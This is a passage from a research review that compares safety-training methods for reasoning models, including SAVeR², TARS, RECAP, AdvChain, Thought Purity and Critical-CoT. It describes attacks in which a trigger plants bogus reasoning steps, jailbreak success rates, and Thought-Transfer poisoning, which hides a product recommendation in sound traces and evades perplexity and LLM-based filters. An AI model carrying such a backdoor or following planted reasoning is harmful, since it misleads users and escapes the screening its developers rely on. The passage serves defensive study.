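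Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the first step must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the new loss must push later steps towards them. The drift towards these directions then grows with the square of training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, so at least early on it grows with the fourth power of training time, and twice as much training would do about 16 times the damage.

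This is a strong argument against checking only the first step but a weaker one against projection, because the theorem describes ordinary training with no correction along the way. If a method removed the y part of every gradient in the example, y would never change. Safety could still come to depend on other directions as the model changes, but a projection that developers update often can follow such shifts. Springer and colleagues make an exception for continuously updated projections. SAVeR² recomputes its reasoning gradient at every step, and its bound already includes curvature through L.

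The OGPSA experiments show why updating the subspace matters. In the DPO runs, Qwen scored 1.57 percent on SimpleQA without projection, 3.35 percent when the method re-estimated the subspace every five steps, and 1.50 percent when it estimated the subspace only once, at the start. The protection for factual accuracy therefore disappeared with a fixed subspace. But MMLU was highest with the fixed subspace, so a stale estimate doesn't harm every ability.

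It is also unclear whether the three conditions hold when reasoning is the ability at risk. The first requires the ability to be concentrated in a few directions, which Springer and colleagues found for safety, using gradients from 100 safe responses. If reasoning depends on many directions, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman suppose, this condition may fail. Even for safety, the experiments didn't test the central mechanism, because measuring the curvature effect took too much computation. They measured overlap with the safety directions instead. This separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones in full fine-tuning of two small models, but it didn't work clearly for LoRA.

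## Experiments that reward safe reasoning or train recovery

Gradient projection and LoRA limit the damage that safety training can do, but in reinforcement learning, the reward determines what the model learns to write in its trace. If the scorer reads only the answer, a refusal gets the full reward even when the trace is full of dangerous detail. Some researchers therefore score the trace as well. Others train the model to recover from bad reasoning, so that a faulty trace is less likely to end in a harmful answer.

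Scoring the trace as well as the answer lets GRPO penalise harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request for a poison recipe four times but works out the dose in one of its traces. Scoring only the answers gives all four responses the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. Scoring the traces too might give the response with the dose 3.5 points and the others 4 each. The mean is then 3.875 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the response with the dose gets an advantage of −1.7 and the others get +0.6. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small deduction produces a strong signal.

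### The SAVeR² training procedure

Sun and colleagues use this kind of scoring in SAVeR², which has three stages. In the first, a warm-up, they fine-tune the model on 100 prompts from STAR-1. Each example has a trace that assesses the request and justifies a refusal, and an answer that declines and suggests a safe alternative. The warm-up gives reinforcement learning a better start. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training reward after 20 steps was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it. After 100 steps, it was 0.89 with the warm-up and 0.72 without it.

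The second stage selects prompts of moderate difficulty. The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times, and the difficulty *d* is one minus the average reward. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest tenth and sample the rest with weights proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a prompt of difficulty 0.5 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one of difficulty 0.9. When they chose prompts at random instead, training failed to converge.

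The third stage is GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems. A program checks the mathematics answers and runs the code. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o grades each response with the help of notes that another model has written about that particular request. The total is the sum of four rewards, each worth at most one point:

| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment | The trace names every key risk and contains no usable detail, such as materials or steps |
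| No malicious content | The answer avoids the specific danger in the request |
| Agreement | The answer follows from the trace, adds no new reasons and does what the trace decided |
| Usefulness | The refusal explains itself and offers a safe alternative |

Sun and colleagues describe the second reward as covering both the trace and the answer, but their published grading instructions for it give GPT-4o only the answer. If they used those instructions, harmful text in the trace directly lowers a response's score by only half a point, through the safety assessment.

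They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without some of the rewards. Its combined BSA score, which gives more weight to the trace than to the answer, was 78.0 with all four rewards. It fell to 52.1 without the safety assessment, 47.9 without the agreement reward and 46.1 without the reward for avoiding malicious content. Removing that last reward also reduced the safety of the answers by far the most, lowering the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 99.6 to 78.2 percent. The comparison did not include a model trained without the usefulness reward.

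### SAVeR² results by model size

The three smaller models are R1 distillations, and the largest is R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters. The table gives percentages before and after training:

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 32.9 → 99.4 | 52.1 → 99.0 | 76.7 → 100.0 | not reported |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 56.0 → 98.0 | 53.2 → 98.4 | 56.0 → 100.0 | not reported |
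| Safe@1 | 51.0 → 95.8 | 71.8 → 98.9 | 85.1 → 99.8 | 94.6 → 98.8 |
| Think@1 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 37.98 → 72.99 |
| AIME24 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | not reported |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 94.0 → 93.2 | not reported |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 → 13.9 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 50.0 → 51.2 | not reported |
| HumanEval | 65.2 → 72.0 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | not reported |
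| MMLU | 41.4 → 40.0 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 67.7 → 64.6 | 86.63 → 85.29 |
| Average accuracy | 45.94 → 47.39 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 73.35 → 73.84 | not reported |

The safety gains are large, and scoring the trace seems to account for much of the improvement in Think@1. Sun and colleagues also trained the models with ordinary GRPO, using a single reward for whether the response was safe. At 7 billion parameters, this produced a Safe@1 score of 98.8 percent, almost the same as SAVeR², but a Think@1 of only 27.3. At 14 billion, Think@1 was 40.9. For the smallest model, SAVeR² had only a small advantage in Think@1, scoring 30.6 against 26.6 for ordinary GRPO. Such a small model may not reason well enough to identify several risks in one request, whatever the reward.

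The 7-billion model's Think@1 of 77.9 is probably a misprint. The combined BSA score is calculated from Think@1 and Safe@1 by a fixed formula, and the other models' scores fit it. For this model, the formula gives a Think@1 of about 72.5, which would still be a very large gain.

However, Think@1 doesn't measure dangerous text in the trace, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often traces contained harmful material before and after training. Their results therefore don't show how well they kept such material out of the trace, which was part of their stated aim.

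### Does SAVeR² avoid a loss of accuracy?

Sun and colleagues claim strong safety for models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters "without compromising general reasoning capabilities". At 671 billion, the only accuracy test they report is MMLU, which mostly measures knowledge. Supporting the claim about reasoning at that size would require results in mathematics or programming.

For the smaller models, the averages support the claim but are very noisy. One AIME24 problem changes the average by 0.67 points, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model lost and more than the 14-billion-parameter model gained. The tables have no error bars, and the AIME24 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt per problem. The 7-billion model's MATH-500 score after training, 93.06, can't come from a single pass through 500 problems, because each is worth 0.2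 points. The table may be comparing an average of several runs with a single run of the untuned model.

MMLU is much more informative because the full test has about 14,000 questions. If Sun and colleagues ran all of it, the standard error of each change is about half a point. The 14-billion-parameter model's loss of 3.1 points would then be more than five standard errors, and R1's loss of 1.3 points would be about three. The smallest model lost 1.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.8. The four models lost one point on average, which is small but hard to reconcile with "no compromise". The loss is hard to see in the five-test average because that average gives MMLU the same weight as AIME24.

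On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss of ten problems is only 1.1 standard errors. But Sun and colleagues tested seven safety-trained versions of this model, including their own, and all seven scored below the untuned one, between 29.5 and 36.1 percent. A lucky score for the untuned model could explain this, since all seven were compared with that one score. However, other groups report similar scores for the untuned model, such as 39.3 percent from Jiang and colleagues. A modest real loss in programming therefore seems more likely than not, at least at this size.

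According to the published settings, the warm-up was one pass over 100 examples in batches of 128, which amounts to a single weight update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. An update that small should barely change a model. Yet the model labelled as fine-tuned, which appears to be the one after the warm-up, already shows most of the LiveCodeBench loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, the corresponding model's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT had risen from 33 to 89 percent. Either the warm-up involved much more training than described or these scores come from a different fine-tuning run.

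Performance changed little in two further checks. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell from 49.8 to 49.6 on GDPval and from 16.0 to 15.7 on ProfBench, which both use detailed criteria to grade professional work. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model from another family, fell from 95.4 to 95.0 percent on MATH-500, a difference of two problems, while its share of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 84 to 100 percent.

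The results are good evidence against a large loss of accuracy like the one Huang and colleagues found, but weak evidence against a loss of one or two points. The headline safety scores for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That version refused harmless requests about twice as often as the version trained with those prompts.

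### When the grader is also the examiner

A model trained against a judge learns to produce what that judge scores highly, which may not be what people want. If the same judge then measures success, its mistakes count as improvements. Sun and colleagues avoided this for StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak by training with GPT-4o and testing with Llama Guard. They also trained a version with a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. That version gave safe responses to 97.5 percent of test prompts on average, compared with 98.7 percent for the version trained with GPT-4o. The gains in answer safety therefore don't seem to depend on one judge's peculiarities.

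Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's grades on 90 percent of traces and 94 percent of answers. The notes written for each request reduced the average difference between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.16 to 0.10. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't rule out a systematic bias that training could exploit.

The problem is more serious for Think@1, because they don't name their judge for BSA. GPT-4o would have been a natural choice, since Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed best with human experts. In that case, the same model would have set the training reward and graded the benchmark answers. Even with another judge, the reward for naming every key risk closely resembles the Think@1 criterion, so part of the jump may come from learning the format that the benchmark rewards. Having people grade a sample of BSA traces would help to separate this effect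 from better judgement of risk.

### Rewarding only the answer

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TARS, which also trains models to reason about safety but doesn't score the content of the trace. TARS starts with light fine-tuning on about 3,600 responses that R1 wrote to 1,000 harmful prompts. Some of the responses may be unsafe, because this stage is meant to teach a varied style of reasoning that reinforcement learning can then improve.

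The second stage uses GRPO on 2,000 harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. For a harmful prompt, a moderation tool gives the answer a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the highest score, so an answer whose highest score is 0.3 for violence gets 0.7. For harmless and ambiguous prompts, a separate model scores how helpful the answer is. A response without properly marked reasoning gets a reward of 0.

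The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. A blanket refusal requires no reasoning, so training that gives it full reward does nothing to preserve reasoning. This is another way safety training could damage reasoning, but changing the mix of prompts was enough to counter it.

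Kim and colleagues built TARS on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that had no reasoning training, so their main experiment can't measure how much reasoning performance an existing reasoning model would lose. Sun and colleagues later applied TARS to the R1 distillations. Average accuracy went from 45.9 to 46.0 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 63.5 at 7 billion and from 73.4 to 72.6 at 14 billion. At least 91 percent of StrongREJECT responses were safe at every size. Think@1 rose by 16 points for the smallest model but by only 4 or 5 for the others. These figures come from a competing group, which may not have tuned TARS as carefully as its own method. But like the results for ordinary GRPO, they suggest that rewarding safe answers does little to improve how larger models assess risks in the trace.

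### Starting from flawed reasoning

Recovery training addresses a different weakness, models' tendency to continue whatever line of reasoning they have begun. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this tendency with five R1 distillations. When the other four models had to continue from the first 200 words of the least safe model's traces, their rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell by 21 percentage points on average. The rate for the largest model, which had been the safest, fell from 72 to 35 percent. Starting the other models with the largest model's reasoning raised their scores by 20 points on average.

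The remedy, RECAP, uses such flawed openings in reinforcement learning. For some harmful prompts, the trace begins with unsafe reasoning from a weakly protected model. For some harmless prompts, it begins with needlessly cautious reasoning from a model that refuses too much. The model being trained must continue the trace, and it earns a high reward only if it abandons the flawed reasoning and ends with a good answer. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the text this model adds, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed openings.

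The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and 3,000 mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report average gains of 12.3 percent on plainly harmful requests and 21.0 percent on jailbreaks, and more helpful answers to harmless requests. The jailbreak tests contained no inserted reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the situation the models were trained on.

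They also report that RECAP did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH and GSM8K and maintained performance on AIME24. All the results are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this literature. However, three fifths of the training prompts were mathematics problems from the same two collections as MATH and GSM8K, and this added practice can hide a loss from the safety training. The comparison shows that flawed openings do no extra harm to mathematical performance, but not whether the safety training as a whole reduces it. Training the same models on the 3,000 mathematics problems alone would test that.

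RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't discourage harmful text in the trace, which is a serious limitation for an open-weight model. A model could explore a dangerous idea at length, then give a safe answer and still earn the full reward.

### Learning from corrected mistakes

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) teaches recovery through supervised fine-tuning. Another model rewrites existing safety examples to include a mistake and its correction. In 800 of the 1,000 examples, the trace starts safely, begins to justify a harmful request, then identifies the danger and returns to a refusal. In the other 200, the request is harmless, and the trace raises needless suspicions before concluding that the model should help.

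Zhu and colleagues motivate this with what they call the snowball effect, in which a small deviation grows until it ruins the answer. They had GPT-4o grade traces step by step and found that harmfulness rose steadily towards the end. But they included only responses that began safely and ended with a harmful answer, so some rise was inevitable. The analysis shows what such failures look like but doesn't measure how common they are.

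AdvChain made answers much safer. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with STAR-1, which also used 1,000 examples, for comparison:

| Test | R1-7B | + STAR-1 | + AdvChain | Qwen3-4B | + STAR-1 | + AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 51.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreaks | 26.0 | 17.3 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| SafeUnlearning, jailbreaks | 45.4 | 28.1 | 9.3 | 79.1 | 37.2 | 17.4 |
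| Inserted harmful reasoning | 74.7 | 54.7 | 9.3 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 |

The advantage over STAR-1 is clearest on jailbreaks and, for R1-7B, on inserted reasoning. A model produced the inserted reasoning by rewriting safe traces so that they turned towards compliance, and Zhu and colleagues made their training examples in nearly the same way. An attacker who inserted reasoning in a different style might succeed more often.

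They conclude that AdvChain doesn't compromise reasoning, but accuracy fell in five of six comparisons:

| Test | R1-7B | + AdvChain | Qwen3-4B | + AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.80 | 93.40 | 97.00 | 96.20 |
| AIME24 | 51.30 | 49.33 | 71.35 | 69.50 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.60 | 36.50 | 53.03 | 52.40 |

The losses range from 0.6 to 2 points, and the average change is a loss of about one point. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, at least five of six would be losses about 11 percent of the time. The results therefore fit either a small safety tax or none. Performance did not collapse, even though Zhu and colleagues updated all the weights over five passes at twice the learning rate of Huang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues used large batches and so made only about 40 weight updates, which may have limited the damage.

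Unlike RECAP, AdvChain trains the model to produce the whole trace, including the passage that justifies the harmful request. This training could therefore put more harmful text into traces while making answers safer. Zhu and colleagues judged only the final answers, so their results don't show whether this happened. Grading the tuned models' traces with a guard model would be an easy check.

### Whether training on checkable tasks preserves safety

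*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, examines whether a model stays as safe as it was when developers use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics or programming. This matters for methods like SAVeR² and RECAP, which include such tasks in safety training.

The theoretical part treats a response as following one of many possible lines of reasoning, *r*. Training makes each line more likely in proportion to w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), where g(r) is its chance of being correct and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If s(r) is the chance that the response is safe, the share of safe responses changes by

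$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\text{mean}(w)}$$

with both quantities taken over the original model's responses. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Suppose instead that a model has two equally likely lines of reasoning, one correct but unsafe and the other wrong but safe. If training triples the weight of the correct one, the share of safe responses falls from 50 to 25 percent.

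The theory treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that responses to harmful prompts won't change if those prompts never earn a reward. But in a real model all prompts share the same weights, so mathematics training can change refusals too, and measuring by how much requires an experiment.

Cho and colleagues used 1,418 harmful prompts to compare six models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they started from. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). It rose by 24.8 percentage points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, one of them s1.1-32B.

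The average for reinforcement learning combines opposite trends. Recalculating it from the results for each dataset gives the same 3.2-point fall, but the whole decrease comes from two models whose rates fell by about 9 and 20 points. Both were built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered most of the harmful prompts before this training. The other four models all became somewhat more harmful, by 2.4 points on average (roughly three standard errors) and by at most 4 points, in a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved safety fairly well in these four models, but not completely.

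The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, because the supervised models learned far more. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model, reinforcement learning raised AIME24 accuracy from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, a gain of one problem, while the supervised models reached 53.3 and 60.0 percent. A model that has hardly changed would probably keep its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence for Cho and colleagues. Its accuracy rose from 64.6 to 78.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 0.3 to 15.6 percent on AIME24, while its rate of harmful responses rose by only 2.6 points. A fair test would compare the two kinds of training at equal gains in accuracy.

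## Attack tests of defences against planted reasoning

RECAP and AdvChain train models to recover from harmful reasoning. On a harmful request, that recovery usually ends in a refusal. In tests with planted reasoning, a refusal still counts as a failure, so an attack success rate means little without the accuracy under attack, the share of attacked questions the model still answers correctly.

### How Thought Purity trains recovery

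Xue and colleagues designed their training method, *Thought Purity*, to help a model recover the right answer, which they rank above refusing. They start with ordinary questions and step-by-step solutions, using GPT-4o to write the solutions where a dataset has none. They then put a trigger into some of the questions and add a bogus reasoning step that points to a wrong answer. A warning tag at the start of the trace marks the input as suspicious, and a pair of tags around the bogus step marks it as harmful. According to their description, the example still ends in the correct answer, so the model should learn to label the bogus step and ignore it.

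Training uses GRPO and LoRA, with separate rewards for the answer and the tags. In the published settings, the model writes two responses at a time. If that was the GRPO group size, the training signal was crude, because any difference in reward between the two responses, however small, would give advantages of +1 and −1. If the two rewards also carry equal weight, a response with the right answer but no tags gets the same total reward as one with the tags but the wrong answer, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

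The prompts in the appendix work against the method's aim. Each includes an example of an attacked question in which the trace labels the bogus step as harmful but still ends in the attacker's answer. If Xue and colleagues trained with these prompts, they showed the model how to spot an attack and still give the attacker's answer. The prompt for GSM8K is also a copy of the one for common-sense questions and contains no mathematics.

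### How much accuracy came back

Xue and colleagues measure recovery with the cure rate, the fraction of the lost accuracy that a defence restores:

$$\text{cure rate} = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here A<sub>clean</sub> is the undefended model's accuracy without an attack, A<sub>attacked</sub> is its accuracy under attack, and A<sub>defended</sub> is the trained model's accuracy under attack. A cure rate of 100 percent means full recovery, and a negative one means that the defence made things worse. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K,

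$$\frac{24.49 - 21.76}{85.82 - 21.76} = \frac{2.73}{64.06} \approx 4.3 \text{ percent}$$

The attack cost the model 845 of the 1,319 questions, and Thought Purity won back 36 of them.

The full results for the two reasoning models, in percent before and after training, are:

| Model and task | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Attack success rate | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, joining letters | 61.3 → 66.7 | 13.3 → 14.0 | 47.3 → 51.3 | 1.4 |
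| R1-8B, common sense | 67.8 → 66.1 | 52.8 → 54.1 | 27.7 → 25.0 | 8.1 |
| R1-8B, GSM8K | 77.0 → 75.7 | 49.3 → 52.9 | 29.4 → 26.0 | 13.2 |
| R1-8B, yes/no facts | 69.8 → 71.0 | 53.7 → 54.9 | 38.5 → 34.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, joining letters | 74.0 → 75.3 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 78.0 → 76.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, common sense | 82.4 → 81.3 | 27.5 → 29.9 | 69.2 → 68.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 85.8 → 86.1 | 21.8 → 24.5 | 62.8 → 58.9 | 4.3 |
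| Qwen3-8B, yes/no facts | 73.1 → 73.6 | 34.1 → 39.4 | 90.2 → 88.2 | 13.6 |

Xue and colleagues claim that Thought Purity "significantly reduces" the attack success rate. The rate fell by between 1 and 4 points in seven of the eight rows and rose by 4 in the other. No fall was much larger than two standard errors. Accuracy under attack rose in all eight rows, so the effect is probably real, but small. After training, the attack still succeeded against Qwen3-8B on more than half of the questions in every task.

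The attack success rate in the table probably counts traces that contain the bogus step, whether or not the final answer is correct. On the yes/no questions, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 124 percent, which would be impossible if every successful attack produced a wrong answer. A narrower rate, which counts answers that match the attacker's aim, fell by between 1 and 8 points in all eight rows. On yes/no questions, this rate includes ordinary mistakes, because any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. R1-8B gets 30 percent of those questions wrong with no attack.

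Xue and colleagues call the relative fall in the narrower rate the "reject rate". A different wrong answer lowers the narrower rate as much as a refusal does, so the reject rate doesn't measure refusals. None of their tables gives the share of questions that the models refused.

Accuracy without an attack rose in five rows and fell by at most 2 points in three. These results show no sign of a large drop in reasoning performance. But Xue and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, which may hide a loss, and they didn't test the models on harder mathematics or programming.

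Xue and colleagues also report that in some responses the model warns that the question may be under attack and then follows the bogus step anyway. In others, it writes the bogus step inside the harm tags and gives the right answer, so a script would have to delete the step before anyone reads the trace. Ideally the model would warn the user and leave the bogus step out, but they say this rarely happened.

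Three features of the tests further limit the results. The reasoning models in the main tests all had 8 billion parameters. The attack used a known trigger from earlier research, and the training data was modelled on that same trigger. Xue and colleagues concede that a model can recognise only the malicious patterns it has learned. Their settings limit a response to 1,024 new tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some wrong answers may be due to responses being cut off rather than to the attack.

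The best evidence for the method comes from a comparison with models trained only with the reward for correct answers. Their accuracy under attack fell in seven of the eight cases, by 2.5 points on average over all eight, while the full method raised it by 2.4. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B dropped to 15.1 percent with the answer reward alone. Xue and colleagues also did the reverse, rewarding R1-8B for going along with bogus steps, and its accuracy under attack on common-sense questions fell from 52.8 to 43.8 percent. The reward for handling bogus steps therefore influences how easily an attacker can mislead a model, though training with it improved these models only slightly.

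The method reduced attack success most on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the success rate on yes/no questions fell from 68 to 23 percent. Accuracy under attack rose only from 41 to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

### Training on worked recoveries

A later method, from *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026), recovered far more. A clean copy of Qwen3 wrote the training examples. It received a poisoned prompt and an instruction to look for the trigger and the bogus step, and wrote a response that pointed out both, ignored them and solved the problem. Truong and Le left the instruction out of the finished examples, much as Lee and colleagues did with their refusal instruction. Half of the training set was clean questions with ordinary answers.

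They trained each model in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on these examples and then with DPO on pairs of responses. For an attacked question, the preferred response ignores the trigger and the rejected one follows the bogus step. For a clean question, the preferred response answers without raising an alarm and the rejected one raises a false alarm.

Under attacks through the prompt, the share of traces containing the bogus step fell from over 80 percent to under 1 percent in all three models tested. The cure rate for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K is (95.9 − 7.8)/(97.5 − 7.8), or 98 percent. It is also 98 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 95 percent for Llama-2-13B.

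The defence probably reduced reasoning performance slightly. With no attack, GPT-OSS-20B's scores fell by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on a set of competition problems and 1.3 on common-sense questions, averaged over three runs.

No one has tested both methods on the same model, so the reasons for the gap between 4 and 98 percent are uncertain. Truong and Le used larger models, and the share of poisoned examples in the prompts may have differed. The kind of training probably matters more, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, and Qwen3-8B rarely recovered on its own. Supervised examples and preference pairs show the model a complete recovery from the start.

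Tests of the separate stages on GPT-OSS-20B, in percent on GSM8K, complicate this account:

| Training | Points out the bogus step | Correct under attack | Correct, no attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.7 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 92.6 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 13.4 |
| DPO only | 24.3 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 1.0 |

DPO alone was about as accurate as the full method, with and without an attack, although the model pointed out the bogus step only a quarter of the time. So labelling the attack, which is central to Thought Purity, can warn an operator but doesn't seem necessary for getting the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points. A loss that large suggests that the false alarms, or the training that produced them, harmed the model, although Truong and Le argue that false alarms are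 harmless because the flagged phrases don't affect the solution.

Truong and Le's claim to have tested the defence on unseen triggers is doubtful, because both triggers in the main tests, a string of symbols and an odd phrase, appear as examples in the description of the training set. A third test used an everyday phrase that isn't among those examples, and the model still answered 91.7 percent of attacked questions correctly. Truong and Le acknowledge that they didn't study attacks triggered by a topic or an intention rather than particular words.

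Reasoning ability explains at most part of a model's vulnerability to these attacks. Xue and colleagues argue that better reasoners are easier to manipulate because they are better at working out the pattern in the poisoned examples. Of their two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B did better on every task without an attack, but under attack it lost 64 points on GSM8K, compared with 28 for R1-8B. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes the same tendency. But in tests by Truong and Le, Llama-2-13B, which solves less than half of GSM8K, followed the bogus step about as often as Qwen3-14B (84 and 87 percent).

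Defences that don't retrain the model did worse. In the GSM8K tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a perplexity filter that looks for unusual words in the prompt left the attack success rate at 65 percent, because it doesn't flag a trigger made of everyday words. Prompting the model to check its reasoning against its answer left the rate at 64 percent, because the bogus step and the wrong answer agree with each other. In one published example, the model wrote that the planted rule was arbitrary but concluded that the solution applied it consistently. Scrambling the reasoning steps and the words cut the rate to 2 percent, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94 to 32 percent. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* found that removing reasoning tags from incoming text is also unreliable, because planted reasoning can work without them.

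### Filtering poisoned training data

Truong and Le also tested their defence on models that an attacker had already fine-tuned to follow a trigger. The defence raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on attacked GSM8K questions from 3.6 to 72.4 percent. Accuracy didn't return to the original 94 percent, because the attacker's fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 74 percent. A developer who ran a benchmark on this model would have noticed that drop.

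The attack in *Thought-Transfer* leaves no such sign. The poisoned examples keep their original questions, sound reasoning and correct answers, and the attack only adds material to the trace, such as a product recommendation. A quality filter like the one behind STAR-1 has little basis for rejecting them. The study tested two poison filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. It compared two versions of the attack, one that appends the planted material to the trace and one that uses a language model to blend it in.

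The first filter removed traces with high perplexity. A threshold that removed 15 percent of the poisoned traces also removed 18 percent of the clean ones, so deleting traces at random would have worked just as well.

For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the consistency of each trace from 1 to 10. A threshold that removed 2 percent of the clean traces caught 4 percent of the poisoned ones. A looser threshold removed 14 percent of the clean traces and caught 41 percent of those with appended material, but only 18 percent of those with blended material. With samples of this size, 18 and 14 percent are statistically indistinguishable, so the rater showed no clear ability to detect well-blended material, although it could recognise an abrupt change of subject.

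At these rates, filtering would barely change the poisoned share of a whole dataset. In the main experiments, 10 of 1,000 training examples were poisoned. At the looser threshold, a developer would throw away about 139 good examples and catch about two of the ten blended poisoned examples. The other eight would make up 0.95 percent of the remaining data, down from 1 percent. The perplexity filter would raise the poisoned share slightly, to 1.04 percent.

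The poisoned traces all dealt with organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. This difference in subject could have made the poison easier or harder for the filters to detect. Comparing poisoned and clean chemistry traces would show whether it did.

Checking accuracy also fails, because a model's scores can rise even when its training data is poisoned. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B learned to reason from a dataset that included poisoned chemistry traces. Its scores rose from 78.0 to 88.2 percent on MATH-500, from 39.4 to 51.0 on GPQA and from 20.0 to 33.3 on AIME24. It also recommended the attacker's chosen product in 69 percent of its answers about online privacy, which the training data never covered. The accuracy gain comes from the good reasoning in the dataset, including the sound part of the poisoned traces. Benchmark scores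 stayed about the same when the share of poisoned examples changed, so even a comparison with a model trained on a clean copy of the data would probably have missed the poisoning.

Removing the planted behaviour after training was no easier. Another three epochs on clean reasoning data lowered the attack success rate only from 81 to 80 percent. On a 3-billion-parameter model, two epochs of DPO on mathematics problems lowered the rate from 60 to 51 percent, but also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.8 to 51.2 percent. With 100 test questions for the attack and 500 for mathematics, the loss of accuracy is about four standard errors and the gain in safety only 1.3. This is a real but poor trade-off between safety and reasoning. However, the preference pairs had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Truong and Le used pairs that showed the attack itself and had far better results with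 the same kind of training, though against triggers made of particular words.

### Filters that caught more

Some filters have done much better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which screens multimodal training data rather than reasoning traces, caught at least 90 percent of the poison in every configuration tested. It removed up to 16 percent of the clean data, about as much as the Gemini rater did at its looser threshold. In one test it removed 10 percent of the clean data and cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Losing some clean data may therefore be acceptable if the filter removes the poison, and the Gemini rater's main failing was that it left most of the poison in.

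*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated system with the same name, does examine reasoning. It trains small models to read a finished trace and label each step as supported or unsupported by what came before. A verdict was counted as correct only if the label on every step was right. On three families of attack, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 51–69 out of 100 to 91–95 after this training. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified.

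This defence can't weaken the reasoning model because it leaves the model unchanged. However, it can only flag a bad trace, not supply the right answer. In Xue and colleagues' terms, it turns a successful attack into a refusal.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on individual traces rather than as a filter for training data, and it might miss the *Thought-Transfer* poison. The system looks for the first step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and a chemistry trace that reasons correctly but also praises a textbook may have no such step. Results from two general-purpose models also suggest that blended poison is harder to detect than broken reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra, given only instructions, scored over 99 on Guo and colleagues' broken traces, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better than chance on poison blended into otherwise sound traces. But the models differ in strength, so a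 newer one might do better on blended poison.

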